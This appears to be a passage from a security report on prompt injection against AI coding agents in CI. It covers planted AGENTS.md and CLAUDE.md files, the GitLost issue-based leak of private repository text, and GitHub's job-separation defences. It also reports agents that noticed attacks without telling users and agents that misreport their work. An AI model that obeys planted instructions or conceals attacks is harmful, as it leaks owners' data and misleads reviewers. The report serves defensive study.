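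In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), poisoned repository files succeeded most often against Codex with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and least often against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 had resisted both of GitInject's instruction files, but that doesn't make it generally resistant. The poisoned files worked best, and the agents raised the fewest alerts, when the user had asked the agent to run the tests, which is one of the most common jobs in CI.

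*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested whether a malicious instruction file leads agents to write less secure code. The researchers gave 36 programming tasks to two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two open models. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Each agent tried each task only once per version of the file, so chance could explain all of these changes.

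The agents' comments did not reliably show whether the code was safe. Claude Code mentioned the instruction file in about two thirds of its final messages, which would at least alert a reviewer. The open models sometimes called the file an attack in their reasoning but rarely told the user. In three of the 18 sessions where this happened, the agent wrote insecure code for a task it had completed securely without the file.

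Two other reports cover agents on developers' own computers. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes tests in which the company Forever Security used planted instruction files to take control of both Codex and Claude Code. Codex followed the files in more than 90% of attempts and Claude Code in roughly half, according to *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack). The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that agents using Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran an attacker's code while checking an outside library for flaws. Those agents may have had different tools and permissions from agents in CI, but the tests are a reason not to assume that a model released after GitInject will resist a planted file.

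### Fixes since the tests

Isbarov and colleagues reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing the attacks, so some may no longer work. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* describes how a stranger's pull request could supply Anthropic's action with the settings file for Claude's extra tools, which could let the stranger run code on the runner and obtain its secrets. Since version 1.0.74, the action has replaced that file with the base branch's copy before Claude starts. The action's code appears to treat CLAUDE.md the same way, which would block GitInject's instruction-file attacks on the Claude reviewer.

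This is better than deleting every Markdown file because the agent still gets the project's real guidance. Projects that follow the action's latest version received the fix automatically, but OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* advises those that pin an older version to update.

The fix covers only the files that Anthropic has listed. Isbarov and colleagues point out that vendors keep adding ways for a repository to guide an agent, such as custom commands and tools, and that each could become a new route for attack. Ordinary files can also mislead an agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the AI Now attack used a project's README, so it avoided the protections that Anthropic had added for configuration files in three patches over six months. If a maintainer has already merged a misleading line into CLAUDE.md, the action will restore that line from the base branch for every review.

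## Keeping secrets and write access out of the agent's job

Some of the simplest defences in the GitInject tests, such as not storing the job token, reduced what a misled agent could do without making the agent harder to mislead. A maintainer can limit the agent much further by moving credentials, and the power to change the repository, out of its job. An ephemeral runner limits how long an intruder has a machine, and this design also limits what the agent can do during that time.

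GitHub Agentic Workflows applies the idea to ordinary CI jobs. GitHub (2026) released the tool as a public preview in June, and according to Rojas, it has been generally available since 28 October, even on the free plan. A maintainer describes a task in plain English in a Markdown file and lists the events that start the task and the changes the agent may propose. GitHub's compiler turns the file into a workflow with several jobs, and the agent, which can be Copilot, Claude or Codex, runs in only one of them.

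GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that sharing one machine between all the steps of a job is convenient for fixed scripts, but lets an agent read credentials from settings files and interfere with other tools. GitHub therefore assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

### A misled triage agent, job by job

Suppose a public project uses an agent to label new issues, and a stranger opens an issue whose text misleads the agent. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the jobs that run next.

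The first job checks whether the person who triggered the workflow has a suitable role in the project. The second cleans the issue's text. It disables @mentions so that the agent doesn't notify people by accident, removes links to sites that aren't on an approved list, and shortens very long text. A misleading sentence still gets through because these steps don't remove ordinary sentences.

When the agent looks up issues and comments, another filter, a gateway between the agent and GitHub, hides text from authors below a chosen level of trust. In public repositories, it shows only text from owners, members and collaborators by default. A project that wants its agent to sort strangers' issues has to relax these checks or have a trusted person approve each issue first. In this example, the maintainer has relaxed them.

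The agent runs in the third job, inside its own container and without any secrets. It still needs access to a model, so a proxy in a separate container holds the model key and forwards the agent's requests. A firewall blocks domains that aren't on an allowlist. The agent can read the repository but can't change it. When it picks a label, a tool writes the proposed label to a file, which the job saves as an artifact.

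A fourth job checks the proposal. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that a model receives the agent's output and the original task, and looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection. If the model reports a threat or the check breaks down, the workflow stops and the issue stays unchanged.

Only the final job has a token that can write to issues. That job applies only the types of change the maintainer declared, up to a set number. If the maintainer declared labels but not comments, the agent can't post a comment, even if the stranger's text leads it to try.

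The table compares this design with a single job in which the agent has a shell, the model key and a token that can write to issues.

| What the misled agent might go after | Everything in one job | Separated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The model key | Can read and disclose it | Can use the model but can't read the key |
| Other secrets in the job | Can read and disclose them | Has none in its container |
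| Other people's issues | Can edit, close or comment on them | Can only propose labels |
| Outside websites | Can contact any address | Can contact domains on the allowlist |
| Code in the repository | Can read it | Can read it |
| A wrong label | Can apply it | Can propose it, and the final job will probably apply it |

A wrong label probably gets through because it looks like normal work, but a maintainer can correct it in seconds. The separated design therefore gives the stranger about as much influence as they would have over a simple labelling script.

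The agent can also still run up a bill. GitHub cautions that the proxy doesn't distinguish between programs inside the agent's container, so any of them can send requests to the model. By default, GitHub limits spending to $10 per run and $50 per workflow in 24 hours. Isbarov and colleagues measured a cost of $1.11 per pull request with Claude Opus 4.7. At that rate, an attack on the owner's budget would reach the daily limit after about 45 pull requests. GitHub would then skip the agent until the limit allowed it to run again, and genuine issues would go unsorted in the meantime.

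### How strong the separations are

The write token is better protected than the model key. The write token is on a different runner, so an intruder who took over the agent's whole machine still wouldn't have it. The model key is on the same machine as the agent, in a different container. A flaw in the container software or the firewall could expose it, and GitHub acknowledges that its other guarantees may not hold if this layer fails. Owners of compatible self-hosted machines can run the agent inside a small virtual machine, which is a stronger barrier but still in preview.

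Some projects no longer need a stored model key. Organisations that use Copilot can pay for the agent's requests through the job token. *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows* presents this as an improvement because it replaces long-lived personal access tokens. Claude and Codex still need their own keys.

A coding agent needs compilers, libraries and the project's own scripts, so too much isolation would make it useless. As a compromise, GitHub gives the container read-only access to most of the runner's disk and hides selected folders by putting empty ones in their place. The protection depends on whether GitHub chose the right folders to hide.

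According to GitHub, the agent's job also restores a cache when it starts and saves one when it ends. Separate jobs can therefore still influence each other through the cache, so the restrictions GitHub introduced in June remain important.

The design leaves investigators more evidence than an ordinary job does. GitHub saves the agent's prompts, proposed changes and network records as artifacts, so they remain after the platform destroys the runner, at least until the retention period ends.

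### GitLost: private data without a stolen secret

On 6 July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed an attack on a workflow built with this tool. Levi's *GitLost* describes how Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public test repository and got the agent to post the contents of a file from a private repository in a public comment. An outsider could have done the same with only the ability to open an issue.

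The attack depended on how the maintainer had configured the workflow. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue, and it gave the agent the issue's title and body. The agent could reply with a comment and read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

Much of the design still worked. The agent didn't disclose a credential, contact an unknown server or make a type of change the workflow didn't allow. The maintainer had permitted it to read the private repository and comment on the public one. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* also points out that the agent acted within its authorisation. GitHub's guardrails should have stopped the disclosure, but the researchers got past them.

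An agent without access to secrets can therefore still have access to sensitive data. The researchers obtained only a README file, but the same access could cover unreleased source code, customer names or reports of unfixed security flaws. These are harder to detect in a comment than a password is. GitHub's tool removes known secrets from saved files by searching for their exact values, and a paragraph of private text has no such value.

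In Noma's test, an automation had assigned the issue, so a check on who started the workflow would presumably have passed, even though an outsider could have written the issue's text. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* reports that Levi attributes the flaw to a mismatch between where an agent's permissions lie and where its inputs come from.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* discusses an earlier attack that followed the same pattern, in which a malicious issue led an agent to reveal private repositories. Willison calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". GitHub now uses the same term to explain the safeguards in Agentic Workflows. In Noma's test, the workflow's settings combined all three elements.

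### Whose fault GitLost was

A standard installation couldn't have leaked the file. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* states that the agent's GitHub tools can read only the current repository and public ones, unless someone adds a credential with broader access. Headlines saying that GitHub's agent leaks private code leave out the need for this added credential.

GitHub's defaults are still partly to blame. A setting restricts which repositories the agent may read, but if the maintainer doesn't set it, the agent can read everything the added credential covers. Someone who adds a broad credential to let an agent read one private manual may therefore expose every private repository in the company. If the setting defaulted to the current repository, the maintainer would have to name each additional one.

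The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub hadn't answered questions from The Register, a technology news site, and hadn't yet added the warning that Noma had proposed for its documentation. Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, reports that GitHub later updated the documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but issued no advisory or CVE, so companies that had already set up such a workflow would have had to reread the documentation to learn about the problem.

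According to Callahan, GitHub recommends limiting tokens to one repository, restricting what a workflow can post publicly, choosing whose text the agent acts on, and having a person review its output. Any one of these could have prevented the disclosure. Limiting tokens would probably interfere least with the agent's work, because an agent that answers issues on a public project rarely needs the company's private code.

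A maintainer can also list the permitted repositories in the trust filter. GitHub Next, the GitHub research group where the tool began, notes in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that the filter can narrow a token's access but never widen it, so a mistake in the filter can't expose more than the token already did.

The October release added enclaves, which Rojas describes as a way to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Enclaves address the right problem, but nobody appears to have published a test of them against GitLost.

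### Settings and custom code that weaken the design

GitLost used an extra read credential, but extra write permissions are a more obvious danger. GitHub says the workflow is read-only "unless you explicitly grant more", and the separate write job protects nothing if the agent can write to the repository directly. The compiler's strict mode, which is on by default, rejects such permissions, so a maintainer should have to deliberately choose to grant them.

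The risk from custom jobs is harder to notice. GitHub lets maintainers add their own steps before the agent runs and jobs that act on its answer. Suppose a maintainer adds a job that takes the name of a test from the agent's output and runs that test with a cloud key. A stranger who misleads the agent may then influence a job that has secrets. Wang and colleagues found this kind of prompt-to-script injection far more often than direct misuse of an agent's tools. GitHub warns that custom steps and integrations need a separate review.

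The threat check has a different weakness, because it is also a language model. By default it uses the same AI engine as the workflow, so text that misleads the agent may also mislead the check. The check has some advantages, since its only task is to look for threats and it sees the finished proposal. But GitHub doesn't appear to have published figures on how many attacks it catches, so it would be unwise to treat a pass as proof that a change is safe.

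Maintainers can choose a different engine for the check or add conventional scanners that look for credentials and known code flaws. They can also turn the check off, and may be tempted to if it keeps blocking legitimate work.

### Guidance for the vendors' own actions

The actions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide leave more of this work to the maintainer. Google's main action is the only one of the three companies' main actions without a built-in check on who can start the agent.

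OpenAI's guidance comes closest to separating reading from writing. In its code-review example, a second job posts the review, but the token in the agent's own job can also write to pull requests, so the separation is only partial.

Anthropic's action gives the agent more authority, because a developer who mentions @claude often wants it to push a finished change. Google responded to the Comment and Control attack by changing its agent's prompt, which doesn't reduce the agent's authority.

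The flaw that Microsoft found in Anthropic's action let one tool read a key that another couldn't. As long as a key remains within the agent's reach, the vendor has to guard it against every tool, including any added later. In GitHub's design, the proxy keeps the key out of the agent's container, so the same barrier covers all the tools inside.

Maintainers who prefer a vendor's action can copy part of this design by giving the agent's job a read-only token and letting a second job make the changes. For issue triage, the second job should accept only labels from a fixed list and ignore anything else in the agent's answer. This protects the repository, but the model key may still be exposed.

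### What a human reviewer can catch

GitHub Agentic Workflows can also require a person's approval before any write job runs. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that no human signed off before the agent acted in Noma's test workflow. A reviewer could have stopped the comment if they had read all of it and recognised the private text.

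Reviewing at this stage has an advantage over watching an agent as it works. The agent's job has already ended and saved its proposal, so the agent can't change it after the review.

But the approval comes too late to prevent some harm. By then the agent has read the data, sent it to the model provider and spent the owner's money. Approval also does little to catch a code review by a misled agent, because a comment that leaves out a serious flaw can look reasonable.

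The time spent on approvals depends on how many of the agent's actions need one. If a project receives 60 issues a day and a maintainer takes 20 seconds to check each proposed label, approval takes 20 minutes a day, and labelling the issues by hand might not take much longer. After several hundred correct labels, the maintainer may also stop reading carefully. It makes more sense to let the agent apply labels without approval and to require a person's approval for changes that are hard to undo, such as public comments by an agent that can read private code.

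To make reviewing easier, GitHub released a public preview on 23 July that lets issue automations attach a reason and a confidence level to a proposed change, and send uncertain changes to a person. The preview covers labels, assignees and closing issues, among other changes, according to *Agent approvals improve workflow control, not security boundaries* (2026). This should help with honest mistakes, since an agent that can't decide between two labels can ask a person.

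The agent's stated reason and confidence level are much less useful if someone has misled the agent, because both come from that agent. In GitLost, a summary might have described the comment as an answer to a colleague's question, which would have sounded harmless. A misled agent may also be highly confident, and a rule that sends only uncertain changes to a person would then let its change through. Projects should therefore require approval based on what a change could damage, not on how sure the agent is.

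Agents can give unreliable accounts of what they did even without an attacker, as AISI's cheating tests showed. A reviewer therefore needs to see the exact comment or code change, where it will appear, and which repositories the agent read. The artifacts that GitHub saves contain much of this, but the reviewer has to open them instead of relying on the summary.

*Agent approvals improve workflow control, not security boundaries* stresses that approval is not authorization. Rejecting a proposed change prevents it only if the agent has no other way to make it. An agent that holds a write token can act without asking, so approval can supplement restricted permissions but can't replace them.

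People can also approve what an agent reads. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance describes a setting that lets agents see a stranger's issue once a trusted member reacts to it. This takes one click and keeps most malicious text away from the agents. But a maintainer may react to an issue just to agree with it, and so let it through without meaning to vouch for it. Even a careful maintainer can miss malicious text if they read only the normal view of the issue, because GitHub hides some text there that an agent can still receive.
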